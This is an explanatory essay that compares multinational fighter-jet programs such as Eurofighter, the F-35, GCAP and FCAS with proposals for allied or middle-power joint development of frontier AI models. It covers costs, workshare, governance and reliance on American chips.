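# Multinational fighter-jet programs as lessons for joint AI development

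## The fighter programs and the AI projects they are compared with

A multinational fighter program is an agreement among several governments to pay for, design and build one combat aircraft together. European countries have worked this way since the 1960s because few of them could afford a modern fighter alone. In the last few years, researchers and some officials have proposed that allies do the same with advanced artificial intelligence, pooling money, computers and people to train a model that none of them could train alone. Fighter programs are an obvious source of evidence about such a plan because fighters are expensive, secret, full of software and politically sensitive, and allied governments have built them together for long enough to have results to examine.

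### Why countries build fighters together

A large part of the cost of a new fighter comes before the first one enters service. Somebody has to pay for the airframe design, the engine, the radar, the software and years of test flights, and that bill hardly changes with the number of aircraft that air forces eventually order. If development costs F and the customers buy N aircraft, each aircraft carries F/N of development cost on top of the cost of manufacturing it. Take an invented F of $30 billion. A country that needs 150 aircraft pays $200 million in development for each of them. Three such countries with one design between them pay about $67 million. (The sum assumes that three governments can run a program as cheaply as one, which plenty of people doubt.)

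National orders are small. Italy has bought 118 Eurofighters in all, according to Marrone (2025), in *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK*, a study from the Rome institute IAI. 郭 (2026), in *德国六代机合作艰难求破局*, an article in the Chinese military's press that draws on foreign reporting, points out that Germany and Spain together would replace too few old jets to spread the development cost of a new one well, so a German-led project would need more partners.

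A government could instead buy American jets. Germany has partly done so. It ordered 35 F-35s in 2022 and plans to buy 15 more, by 郭's count. But imported jets give a country's own design teams no work, and teams without work break up and are hard to rebuild. According to Marrone's study, fear of losing these teams was behind the British decision to start again. The UK's combat-aircraft industry faced decline because no successor to Eurofighter was planned, and in 2018 the government backed a group of four companies, Team Tempest, to prevent it. Germany's cabinet adopted an aviation strategy in June 2026 with a similar aim, to give German industry a leading role in military aircraft projects.

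So the partners' two goals, saving money and keeping skills at home, conflict. The cheapest joint fighter would probably have one lead designer and one factory, whereas keeping skills at home requires giving every partner serious work. Governments settle this tradeoff, well or badly, through the workshare, the division of design and production work among the partner countries.

### Four programs

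Eurofighter is the oldest of the programs that people now cite. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain committed to the twin-engine Typhoon in the 1980s, after France left the talks. A prototype flew in 1994, and air forces began receiving aircraft in 2003. The four governments buy through a shared agency, NETMA (the NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency), which signs contracts with Eurofighter GmbH, a company near Munich. Its shareholders, Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo, build the aircraft in their own plants. Marrone argues that NETMA had too little authority over governments with different buying plans. He also criticizes *juste retour* ("fair return"), the rule that a country's firms receive work in proportion to what the country pays or buys. Even so, the Typhoon is still in production, and Italy expects to fly its own into the 2060s.

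The F-35 is an American program with foreign partners. The US Defense Department chose Lockheed Martin's design in 2001, and eight other countries (the United Kingdom, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway) paid into its development, in tiers that reflected their contributions. The United States removed Turkey from the program in 2019. The jet first flew in 2006, and the US Marine Corps declared its version ready for combat in 2015. The F-35 Joint Program Office, which belongs to the Defense Department and includes staff from partner countries, runs the program, with Lockheed Martin as prime contractor. Other countries, including Japan and Germany, have since bought the aircraft without joining its development. Lockheed Martin has delivered more than a thousand F-35s, far more aircraft than any other program here has produced. Marrone reports that Italian officials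 and firms were nevertheless frustrated by how little technology the United States shared and by the "black boxes", components whose inner workings their users could not see.

GCAP, the Global Combat Air Programme, is in large part a reaction to those two experiences. It grew out of Britain's Tempest project, which Sweden and Italy joined in 2019. Italy stayed, but by 2022 Sweden was only marginally involved, worried about cost and still committed to its own Gripen fighter. Britain, Italy and Japan launched GCAP in December 2022, aiming to field a stealth fighter by 2035. Japan had earlier turned down a Lockheed Martin proposal for a hybrid of two American jets because the company would disclose too little of the technology.

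The three GCAP countries hold equal shares in the program. A treaty they signed in December 2023 created the GCAP International Government Organisation (GIGO), whose executive arm, the GCAP Agency, acts as the customer. The contractor is Edgewing, an equally owned joint venture that BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company backed by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries set up in 2025. Edgewing is also the design authority, with the final say on the aircraft's design and later changes to it. In July 2026 the three countries gave it a £4.6 billion development contract (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). The agency signed for all three, and the contract runs for 18 months, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Next-generation fighter design work funded under trinational program*. Edgewing opened an engineering site in Turin in October,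 and British and Japanese sites should follow within months (West, 2026, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*).

France and Germany announced FCAS (the Future Combat Air System) in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. They wanted a crewed fighter that would fly with drones from about 2040 and exchange data with them over a shared network. FCAS never had a treaty body like GIGO or a joint company like Edgewing. France's arms procurement agency signed contracts for all three governments, and Dassault Aviation of France had to work on the fighter with Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain. The crewed fighter project ended in June 2026, after the French and German companies failed to agree on who would lead it.

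### GCAP's membership at the end of 2026

The failure of FCAS left Germany without a future fighter and made GCAP more attractive to outsiders. Canada's defence minister discussed the program in Tokyo in June (Reuters, *Canadian defence minister says he discussed GCAP fighter with Japanese counterpart*, 2026), and Canada became an observer a month later. *New British prime minister gains early defense win* (Young, Hepher and Plucinska, 2026) calls this GCAP's first expansion beyond its three founders.

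Germany is a harder case. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Chancellor Friedrich Merz joint development within GCAP in October, according to dpa-AFX's *Pistorius will schnell Klarheit über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026). On November 2 the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said he would sound out Italy and Japan within two weeks and that time was a critical factor. Five days later he gave a longer timetable, expecting a decision in principle by the end of March 2027, and said he wanted German industry to have a part in whatever came next, according to *Pistorius* (2026) on the aviation site aero.de.

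The main obstacle is what kind of membership Germany would get. 郭 explains that an observer can share information and buy the aircraft later but takes no part in developing it, and Germany wants its companies involved in development. All three founders have to consent. Britain is the keenest, since Germany would bring money, technology and orders. Japan has the most to lose from renegotiating the settled division of work, because that could delay the new jet, which it needs in 2035 to replace its F-2 fighters.

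Reports conflict on whether Italy wants Germany as a full partner in GCAP. *Italy backs rapid German membership path into GCAP fighter program* (Kington, 2026) reports that in mid-November Rome strongly denied a press report that it opposed partner status for Germany and said it fully backed German membership. On November 30 Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni welcomed Germany's interest at a press conference with Merz. Yet her defence minister, Guido Crosetto, had reportedly proposed to Britain and Japan that same month that Germany be only an observer, like Canada, according to *Italian PM Welcomes Germany's Consideration to Join GCAP* (2026), a dispatch by the Japanese agency Jiji Press. Both accounts could be true if Italy sees observer status as a first step toward full membership, but that is a guess. At the start of December GCAP has three full members and one observer. Germany is still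 only considering joining and is also exploring a jet with Sweden.

### What a frontier model is and what it takes to build one

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best capability of its time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic with hundreds of billions or more adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random. In training, the network takes in a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, then an algorithm measures the error and nudges each weight in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments of text, then train the network further on worked problems, software tasks and people's judgments of which answers are good. The final weights are the model, and they contain everything it has learned.

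The first requirement is compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. As a common rule of thumb, training needs about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of text fragments it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, a large model from 2024, had 405 billion weights and learned from roughly 15.6 trillion fragments, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Jupiter, a German public supercomputer, has 24,000 AI chips. If each chip managed 400 trillion useful operations a second, Jupiter could repeat that run in about six and a half weeks, but the scientists who normally use it could run nothing else in that time. Frontier models in late 2026 take much more compute to train, and laboratories also use a lot of compute on experiments that never reach the public.

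American firms controlled nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute in October 2025, while China had 15 percent and Europe 5 percent, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that argues for a multinational project. All countries outside the US and China, including those in Europe, together had about a tenth.

The essay's outlook is more hopeful for the next requirement, researchers. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Because either is enough, the 87 would include a Canadian who has spent ten years at a laboratory in San Francisco, and a joint project would have to lure that person away from a very well-paid job.

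Data and know-how are harder to count. Much of the text that models learn from is on the public internet, but developers also license private collections, pay specialists to write problems and solutions, and use existing models to generate practice material. Their trade secrets include which data to mix in what proportions, how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, and which promising ideas failed. A few thousand employees carry most of this knowledge in their heads. A government can buy chips if the seller's government permits it, but it can't buy ten years of developers' experience off the shelf.

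Training the Llama model produces a file of about 810 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing, whereas each additional fighter needs its own engine, its own radar and months of factory work. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power, whether a partner country or a thief, can run the model without asking permission. Running it costs money, and the cost grows with use. The OECD.AI essay compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies.

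A country that receives one set of weights and no later ones will also soon have an outdated model, because a model that leads the field in spring may well be behind several others by winter. Staying at the frontier requires paying to train new models repeatedly.

### Why middle powers consider building one together

In this debate, a middle power is a country with real economic and technical weight but far less AI capacity than the United States or China, usually the UK, Japan, Canada, Korea, France or Germany. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes their position as a dilemma. If they rely on foreign models, another country can restrict or cut off their access, foreign law governs the protection of their data, and foreign developers decide how the systems behave. If they hold back from AI to avoid this, their economies, science and armed forces may fall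 further behind every year. Building a model together looks like a way out, and the reasoning is the same as with aircraft. Partners can split the large fixed cost of training, and each country then runs its own copy on its own chips and pays only for what it uses.

The size of the cost is less clear. The essay estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years, and concludes that a coalition can still afford it. Those figures are too low if they leave out the data centers, the failed experiments and the next model. By the essay's figures, American technology companies announced more than $300 billion of AI investment in a single year, while the European Union had committed a little over €20 billion to AI computing. Europe plans to have five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialized chips each by 2027, but they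 would be spread across several countries, and somebody would have to make them work as one system. A French-British collaboration is developing methods for training across separate national centers without moving the data, but this does not prove that the approach works at the frontier.

In response to the funding gap, the essay cites DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France as developers that came close to the leaders while spending less. It also suggests that a public project could aim for reliability and trustworthiness instead of competing on every benchmark. That is a reasonable goal, but a different one from matching the leaders, since a coalition that settles for a dependable second-rank model would still have to get the strongest capabilities from somebody else.

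The essay cites three precedents: CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; Airbus; and ITER, the unfinished international fusion reactor. These are favorable comparisons, since CERN publishes its physics and has no product to protect, and Airbus became known for airliners, which any airline can buy. Fighter programs are a closer match on the points that governments would fight over. The partners guard their secrets from one another, each wants jobs and skills at home, and an American product is always available as an alternative.

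The debate includes three views of what middle powers should do. The first is that they should build a frontier model together as equals, as the GCAP countries are trying to do with their fighter. The second is that they should join a project led by one country, as the F-35 partners did. The third is that they should sign access deals, which secure the use of another country's models, unless governments are willing to fund a joint project in full. Supporters of these views disagree about whether dividing work by country makes the product worse, whether pooling resources saves money, and how much delay it causes. They also disagree about who would control the source code (the program text engineers need to understand and change a system), upgrades and exports, and about what happens to the others when one partner leaves.

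## The case for building together as equals

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed argument for a joint frontier model. It is the memo behind *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, and its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning and Turing Award winner. The memo proposes that members govern the project together and have guaranteed access to whatever it produces. They would be equals only in a loose sense, because the memo doesn't call for equal shares like those held by GCAP's founders.

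### Dependency or weakness

The authors describe the middle powers' dilemma as a choice between dependency (relying on foreign models) and weakness (holding back from AI). Besides cutting off access, they add, a foreign supplier could copy customers' data, withhold its best models or raise prices. Public services are a particular worry because citizens who distrust the supplier can't opt out of the tax office, while a company can look for another supplier. In a footnote, the authors describe a worse outcome than either, in which AI does so much of the work that a country without it can't take part in some industries at any price.

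Something close to the cut-off they feared happened seven months later. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody until the government lifted the controls, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings. Although the suspension was temporary and affected Americans too, foreign ministries that relied on those models would have had no say in it.

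In *Airbus for AI*, Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways of getting frontier AI, using a table they adapted from Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025). The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model, while an open model has weights that anyone can download.

| Strategy | Near the frontier? | Sovereignty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Yes, but several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | Weak | Low at first, with high continuing dependency |
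| Adopt open models | More than six months behind, and the gap could grow | Partial | Low |
| Back national champions | Behind, with fragmented efforts | Partial, and may need foreign owners | High for each country |
| Build in a multinational partnership | Achievable | Strong, through collective governance | Shared |

The authors based these ratings on their own judgment, and the last row describes a project that did not exist at the time. They also acknowledge that all four strategies need powerful chips, which in practice means American ones.

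Open models are the obvious cheap alternative, and the one the authors discuss at greatest length. They concede that open models may be adequate for many commercial uses, and that some trailed the leading models by only three months on certain capabilities. But licenses can restrict how they are used. Meta's, for example, prohibits most military uses of its Llama models. Once open models become dangerous enough, security agencies will press developers to stop releasing them. Following the leaders also gets more expensive over time. The leaders' revenue pays for their next models, while the follower's whole economy works with inferior tools and its government has to keep subsidizing the effort to catch up. If AI systems come to match the best human AI researchers, the gap could grow even faster.

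### What the members would pool

The first cost is compute. The projection starts from $480 million for the leading training run in 2025 and multiplies it by 2.4 for each later year, the growth rate from 2016 to 2024. That gives about $1.2 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The cluster of chips that such a run needs starts at $3 billion and grows by a factor of 1.9 a year, reaching $20.6 billion in 2028. Five countries that split the 2028 cluster evenly would pay about $4.1 billion each, which is a lot for a science budget but not very much for a defense budget.

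The real cost would be higher, because the training figures leave out salaries and cover a single run, while a leading laboratory may do several in a year. The paper also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, who expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026. According to the paper, however, a coalition would not have to match American spending. It could focus on a general model with good reasoning and planning, which companies in the member countries would then adapt, and leave other parts of the industry alone. The coalition could rent chips at first, but the paper recommends moving to machines that members own, since a foreign provider can also cut off access.

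Europe's public AI gigafactories are behind the schedule in the memo, which assumed five by 2027. The European Commission opened a tender for up to seven only in July 2026, and Brookings expects the first to start running in about mid-2028.

Abecassis and colleagues point out that Meta had plenty of chips and data but still struggled to reach the frontier. They think this was partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. A joint project would try to "call home" researchers with ties to its members by offering high salaries, large computers and a public purpose. Members would also share the cost of paying experts to label data, and would add data from their governments and industries.

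### How the Blueprint would organize the work

Under the proposal, the project would have a few core sites, fewer than the number of member states, because researchers need to work alongside one another and a single large cluster still has some advantage over several linked ones. Some members would therefore be paying for a laboratory in another country.

They are less definite about what members would get in return. Members could contribute money, chips, data or people, and their rights to use the model could grow with the contribution. They offer CERN's system of proportional contributions as one example. Alternatively, every member could have the same rights. The founders would decide whether to license the model, run it centrally for the members or publish it. Whatever they choose, they need rules for sharing trade secrets, because AI developers protect their methods far more through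 secrecy than through patents.

Managers would run the project day to day under the member states' oversight, without waiting for long rounds of consensus. The authors also make responsible development a goal, partly because they think it would help with hiring. Many researchers dislike working on powerful systems behind closed doors, which the authors see as an advantage for a public project. Responsible development might also help with sales, because industries where mistakes are costly want AI they can control and rely on. The authors believe countries with strong courts and data protection are well placed to supply it.

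Their last design feature is a set of technical bets. They doubt that adding more chips and data, which has improved models so far, is the best approach for a coalition with less of both. They would fund many small, exploratory projects and only a few large training runs. Members could share pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and then develop the resulting model separately for their own uses.

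Members would keep some benefits even if the project fell short. Ben Harack, a co-author, argues in Oxford DPIR's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project* that they would have stronger AI industries at home even if the collaboration dissolved. The memo makes a similar point about trained people, good data and infrastructure. But it also concedes that only a model competitive with the frontier would reduce the two dangers it opens with, so these benefits would be secondary.

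### Airbus for AI

Tan and colleagues, writing three months before the Blueprint, worried more about attracting customers. France has a well-regarded AI company, Mistral, yet by their figures its chatbot had less than 4 percent of the French market in mid-2025, while ChatGPT had about 80 percent of the world market. Tan and colleagues also complain that hardly anyone uses the models trained by public laboratories in Sweden, Spain and Singapore. They are equally critical of non-profit research consortia, including proposals for a "CERN for AI", which in their view spread a fixed budget over many separate research agendas and never develop a product. The two leading plans for a joint laboratory therefore differ on the value of CERN as a model, which is one of the Blueprint's main precedents.

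The brief instead proposes a single Public AI Company, a partnership of governments and firms that would build frontier models and sell access to them. Each country would join through a national entity, which could be a private firm such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, or something new. The company would handle pre-training, pooled computers, branding and product strategy, and offer customers one service instead of twenty. The national entities would adapt the models to local languages and data, run them in local data centers and answer to local politicians. The brief compares these entities to national airlines, which own and fly the aircraft that Airbus makes.

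The company would begin with "four labs, not twenty". It could start even smaller: the authors estimate that ten people from two laboratories could produce a trial version in three months with about $150,000 of computing time. They would have the company mostly distribute other people's models at first, rather than start with a $2 billion training run, because good open models already exist and the company would first need users. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan argue that distribution alone is not enough and that middle powers will also have to close the gap in capability.

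The brief predicts that private firms won't coordinate unless governments step in or somebody offers to buy them. This may be too pessimistic. Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha announced a strategic partnership in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026), although a partnership between two companies is much less than a joint frontier laboratory.

### How Airbus became one company

Airbus began as an agreement between governments. In the late 1960s Boeing and McDonnell Douglas dominated the airliner market, and no European manufacturer sold enough aircraft to compete with them. France and Germany went ahead with a joint airliner, the A300, in 1969. Britain's government had pulled out that year, but a British company, Hawker Siddeley, stayed on as a supplier and built the wings.

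The French and German manufacturers set up Airbus Industrie in December 1970 as a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form that lets separate companies run a shared activity without merging. Spain's CASA joined in 1971, and British Aerospace joined in 1979 with a 20 percent share. Airbus Industrie marketed the aircraft and coordinated the work. The partners kept their own factories, staff and accounts, and sold Airbus Industrie the sections they made. Governments lent the partners much of the development money, which the partners repaid out of sales. The A300 entered service in 1974. Tan and colleagues explain that over time France specialized in avionics and final assembly, Germany in fuselages, Britain in wings and Spain in tails.

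This arrangement was awkward because each partner was both an owner of Airbus Industrie and a supplier to it. A partner that charged more for its wings or fuselage kept the extra money, while all the owners shared the cost, and nobody at the center could see what a section had cost to make. As Airbus grew, the case for one set of accounts and one management became hard to resist. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into a new group, EADS. In 2001, about thirty years after the consortium began, EADS and Britain's BAE Systems turned Airbus into an ordinary company, which took over the factories that built its aircraft. EADS held 80 percent and BAE held 20 percent. BAE sold its share to EADS in 2006, and the whole group is now called Airbus.

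Tan and colleagues take Airbus as their model because, in their view, it succeeded by meeting a clear market need. Governments got it started with money and early orders, and it went on to compete with larger American rivals. The partner countries also kept real skills at home. For the legal form, Tan and colleagues would consider an Airbus-style merger, a cooperative like the early Visa, or a looser federation, but they think a custom design is most likely.

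They acknowledge that governments will want to favor their own companies, and that corporate lobbying could produce a model that nobody buys. To limit this, they rule out permanent national quotas and want managers to follow customers' needs. Too many rules would slow the company down, and subsidies could leave it dependent on public money, so they ask for clear milestones and a plan for closing it if it fails. They also fear that governments will lose interest, and cite ITER and Europe's Galileo navigation satellites as projects that wavering support delayed.

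### Smaller ambitions in 2026

Brookings also wants middle powers to work together, with Europe, Japan and South Korea at the center, but it doesn't call for a full frontier laboratory. Chinese developers give away models close to the frontier, which weakens the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. The paper says a coalition should adapt American or Chinese open models where it can do so safely and cheaply. The aim is "modular sovereignty", meaning enough capacity and choice at important points that no single supplier can dictate terms. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, similarly favors partnerships built on complementary strengths over independence, which she thinks middle powers can't attain.

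The Brookings plan still includes shared training runs, but it concentrates on AI for machines and industry. China is formidable even in that field, having installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The coalition would therefore focus on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defense, where buyers may refuse Chinese controllers however cheap they are. It could start with Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is building models for robots.

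This narrower goal costs more, several hundred billion dollars over several years, because it covers energy, semiconductors and deployment as well as models. Brookings admits that the most likely European and national funds amount to tens of billions. It proposes closing part of the gap through public purchasing. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, compared with up to €10 billion in public money for the gigafactories. If governments promised suppliers a fixed share of their purchases in certain categories, the suppliers could borrow against the contracts, much as early orders helped Airbus. The paper contrasts this with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for.

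Seven European countries have taken a step toward a joint laboratory. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission to combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory will be a non-profit, with €800 million in private commitments over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. Not counting the public computing time, the private commitments average €160 million a year, a small fraction of the Blueprint's estimate for one leading training run in 2027.

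### What the plan has to assume

Building as equals requires governments to accept an unequal division of work. The Blueprint has fewer core sites than members. Under "Airbus for AI", some countries would help with pre-training while others mainly adapted and ran the finished model. These roles would change as laboratories gained or lost skills. Ministers would have to defend this division to voters who had paid for the project and saw the most interesting jobs go abroad.

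The plan also assumes that one joint effort replaces several national ones, and that coordinating it doesn't use up the savings. The Blueprint projects infrastructure costs in the tens of billions of dollars, while Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment puts the price at about $500 billion over four years, as Reed (2026) reports. If Leicht is closer, clever engineering would have to make up a very large difference.

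Control is harder to quantify. Members need to agree on who may use the model, for what purposes, and who may change it. In Aventine's *The Fight to Keep AI from Becoming a Two-Nation Technology* (2026), Leicht says he can't imagine enough countries putting in serious money without fighting over who controls the technology. Bengio accepts that this would be difficult but thinks countries should try, if only to practice governing powerful AI together. Brookings suggests giving contributors matching rights to infrastructure and intellectual property, and requiring a supermajority vote for major spending so that no member can dominate or block the rest.

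The coalition also needs the United States to keep selling it chips, which isn't certain. Japan, South Korea and the EU have signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that would bar signatories from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Reuters, which reported the draft in August, couldn't establish whether Washington would send it.

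Finally, governments would have to keep paying for one model after another, through elections and budget cuts. Brookings proposes making access to shared computers and models depend on continued contributions, and using long-term purchasing commitments to discourage members from leaving. Those commitments would matter most when the joint model was clearly worse than an American one and a member's own hospitals and ministries wanted to switch.

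## The case for joining a project led by one country

Equal partners have to agree on almost everything, including who hosts the laboratory and who may change the model. Another group of proposals puts one capable country in charge, as in the F-35 fighter program. The leader supplies most of the money and expertise and has the final say. The other countries pay less and get some influence, some work and early access to the product in return. The United States, whose companies already train the strongest AI models, would lead the AI project.

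### What the F-35 partners got for their money

The eight foreign partners each joined the development phase at one of three levels, depending on how much they paid. The figures below come from *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Joint Strike Fighter is the report's name for the jet. The figures exclude non-cash contributions, such as the F-16 Denmark offered for flight tests.

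| Country | Level | Cash for development | Share of cost | Staff in program office | Planned purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | I | $2,056 million | 6.2% | 10 | 150 |
| Italy | II | $1,028 million | 3.1% | 5 | 131 |
| Netherlands | II | $800 million | 2.4% | 3 | 85 |
| Turkey | III | $175 million | 0.5% | 1 | 100 |
| Australia | III | $144 million | 0.4% | 1 | 100 |
| Norway | III | $122 million | 0.4% | 1 | 48 |
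| Denmark | III | $110 million | 0.3% | 1 | 48 |
| Canada | III | $100 million | 0.3% | 1 | 60 |
| United States | Leader | $28,565 million | 86.3% | Ran the office | 2,443 |

Partner countries' influence over the F-35 depended on how much money they put into its development, not on how many jets they planned to buy. Turkey and Australia each planned to buy more jets than the Netherlands, yet each had one person in the program office and no direct vote on the aircraft's requirements. Britain's staff in the office included the deputy director of the systems engineering team. Britain also got its military's needs written into the requirements and took part in choosing the winning design. It had been a partner in defining those requirements since December 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program*. According to a list published by the F-35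 Joint Strike Fighter Program, Britain signed up for full development in January 2001, nine months before the Pentagon picked Lockheed Martin, and Canada, Turkey, the Netherlands and Italy signed in 2002.

Rights to technical data followed the same order. Britain could use the data for its own future work on any version of the jet, Italy for two of the three versions and the Netherlands for one. Level III partners could use it only for the joint project. All eight partners would receive their aircraft before later foreign customers. The partners' companies could compete for subcontracts but had no guaranteed share, and some did very well. BAE Systems builds the tail, Rolls-Royce makes the vertical-lift system, and Italy has its own final assembly line, according to the Congressional Research Service.

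These levels applied only to development. According to the Congressional Research Service, a later agreement on production, maintenance and upgrades has no levels and divides costs by planned purchases. Britain's $2 billion therefore bought influence mainly before the design was settled. An AI project would have no such cutoff because it would keep developing new models, and partners might have to pay for their level again every year or two.

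The partners also had some protection from rising costs. GAO found that the estimated cost of the development phase rose from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion between 1996 and 2003, and that the United States did not make the partners pay any of the increase. But the Pentagon could respond to higher costs by buying fewer jets or delaying them, which would raise the price for everybody.

### Why the United States wanted partners

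The United States paid 86 percent of the jet's development cost, so it is not obvious why it wanted partners. The Pentagon brought them in even though the Defense Science Board, one of its advisory panels, had recommended in 1994 designing the jet with exports in mind but keeping joint development to a minimum. The board warned that partners would complicate management and demand sensitive technology.

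Kapstein (2005), in *Capturing Fortress Europe*, reviews the usual explanations for why the United States brought allies into the program and finds most of them weak. Allied air forces can operate together without flying the same aircraft. The Pentagon needed little foreign technology, and when it had wanted Britain's jump-jet design for an earlier aircraft, it bought a license. The Pentagon could also have spread the financial risk by splitting the contract between Lockheed Martin and Boeing. Kapstein gives more weight to political risk, because Congress would find it harder to cancel a jet that allies had helped pay for.

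Kapstein thinks the United States shared work on the F-35 to win export sales. The US procurement budget fell by about 37 percent between 1994 and 2000, while exports grew from 22 to 37 percent of the American defense-aerospace industry's sales. Europeans were building three fighters of their own, and American officials feared a "Fortress Europe" that would shut out US weapons. Kapstein calls the arrangement a Trojan Horse because work on the F-35 gave European companies and their employees a reason to lobby for buying it.

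Much of his evidence is circumstantial, and he acknowledges a reviewer's objection that Europeans did contribute significant technology. Britain also had a simpler reason to join early, since the Royal Navy and the US Marine Corps both needed a replacement for the Harrier jump jet. Still, the figures support his argument. The partners put in $4.5 billion and expected to buy 722 aircraft. Those orders would have been worth about $55 billion at the program's average cost in 2003, which was $200 billion for about 2,600 jets.

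### Belfield's proposal for AI

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, sets out the fullest version of this plan for AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The paper proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and leading companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. The partnership would train frontier models in data centers inside the United States, protected by American security agencies.

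Belfield starts from rising costs. On the trend he saw in 2024, a frontier training run could take 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about 2,600 times as many as Llama 3.1. The data center would draw five gigawatts and require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Only a few giant companies, a national government or an allied project could build it, and Belfield ranks these three options on seven criteria.

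| Criterion | Best | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a harmful race | Allied | Private | National |
| Low risk of conflict | Allied | Private | National |
| Resistance to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

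Belfield ranks companies last on safety because competition pushes them to release models quickly. A national project could keep secrets best, but rivals would find it threatening and a government could use it against its own democracy. Involving allies would make it harder to arrange a secret training run or a surprise attack. These rankings are his own judgments, and an option's last place on feasibility could outweigh all its first places. He also leaves out of the ranking an allied project without the United States, which he treats as a fallback.

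Including allies would benefit the United States by spreading the borrowing across several governments. Allies also control resources the United States needs. The Netherlands and Taiwan have essential parts of the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada have researchers, and France, Canada and Scandinavia have plentiful electricity. Allied participation could also reassure China that the project was not preparation for an attack.

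The drawbacks are that Washington would have to share decisions and benefits, and that more people could leak or steal secrets. Belfield thinks formal voting would risk gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He therefore expects the US government to make the decisions and to inform or consult its partners, who could withdraw. Britain had more say than that in the F-35 program. Belfield's arrangement also weakens the ratings in his table, because the allied project's high marks for legitimacy and resistance to misuse depend on allies being able to restrain the United States.

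He would build the partnership in phases. Governments would first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance, since other buyers would already have claimed the current one. The partnership would then train a frontier model and give members access, either through a central service or by sending the weights to licensed organizations in each country. Inspectors would check that those organizations didn't copy the weights or make dangerous changes. If the pilot worked, members would pay for a larger cluster and a new model every year or two, so no member would have to commit the full sum upfront.

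In the fourth phase the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield would not ban competitors. Instead, chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else until the next generation arrived. Mistral or Cohere would have to join or settle for smaller models. He acknowledges that going from about four frontier projects to one would concentrate power and reduce the variety of approaches. (A fifth phase would add monitoring agreements with adversaries.)

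Belfield considers the F-35 a closer precedent than CERN, which has little military importance and includes rival states. He does like how CERN expanded one machine at a time. He also cites the American Polaris and Trident missiles on British submarines, and the CFM56 airliner engine, which Safran of France and GE of the United States build together. But Britain did not help run the missile programs, and the engine is a commercial venture, so of these examples only the F-35 shows what happens when allied governments pay into an American-led development program.

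The F-35 cost about $70 billion to research and develop, according to the Congressional Research Service. He mistakenly gives the initial research and development cost as $400 billion, which is roughly the cost of the whole American acquisition program. Since he calls that $400 billion comparable to the cost of a cluster for a 10²⁹ run, the AI project would be more than five times as large as the precedent. If partners paid the same shares as they did for the F-35, a $400 billion cluster would cost Britain about $25 billion and all eight partners together about $55 billion, leaving the United States to pay roughly $345 billion.

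### Aligning with a superpower

Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a looser arrangement that it calls alignment. A middle power commits to either the American or the Chinese AI ecosystem in return for guaranteed access, preferential treatment and lower costs, but doesn't have to help develop anything.

The United Arab Emirates, for example, joined an American-led project by becoming the first foreign partner in Stargate, a program to build AI data centers. The Emirates used their capital, energy and location to obtain advanced models and investment in infrastructure. Few middle powers have as much spare money and energy to offer.

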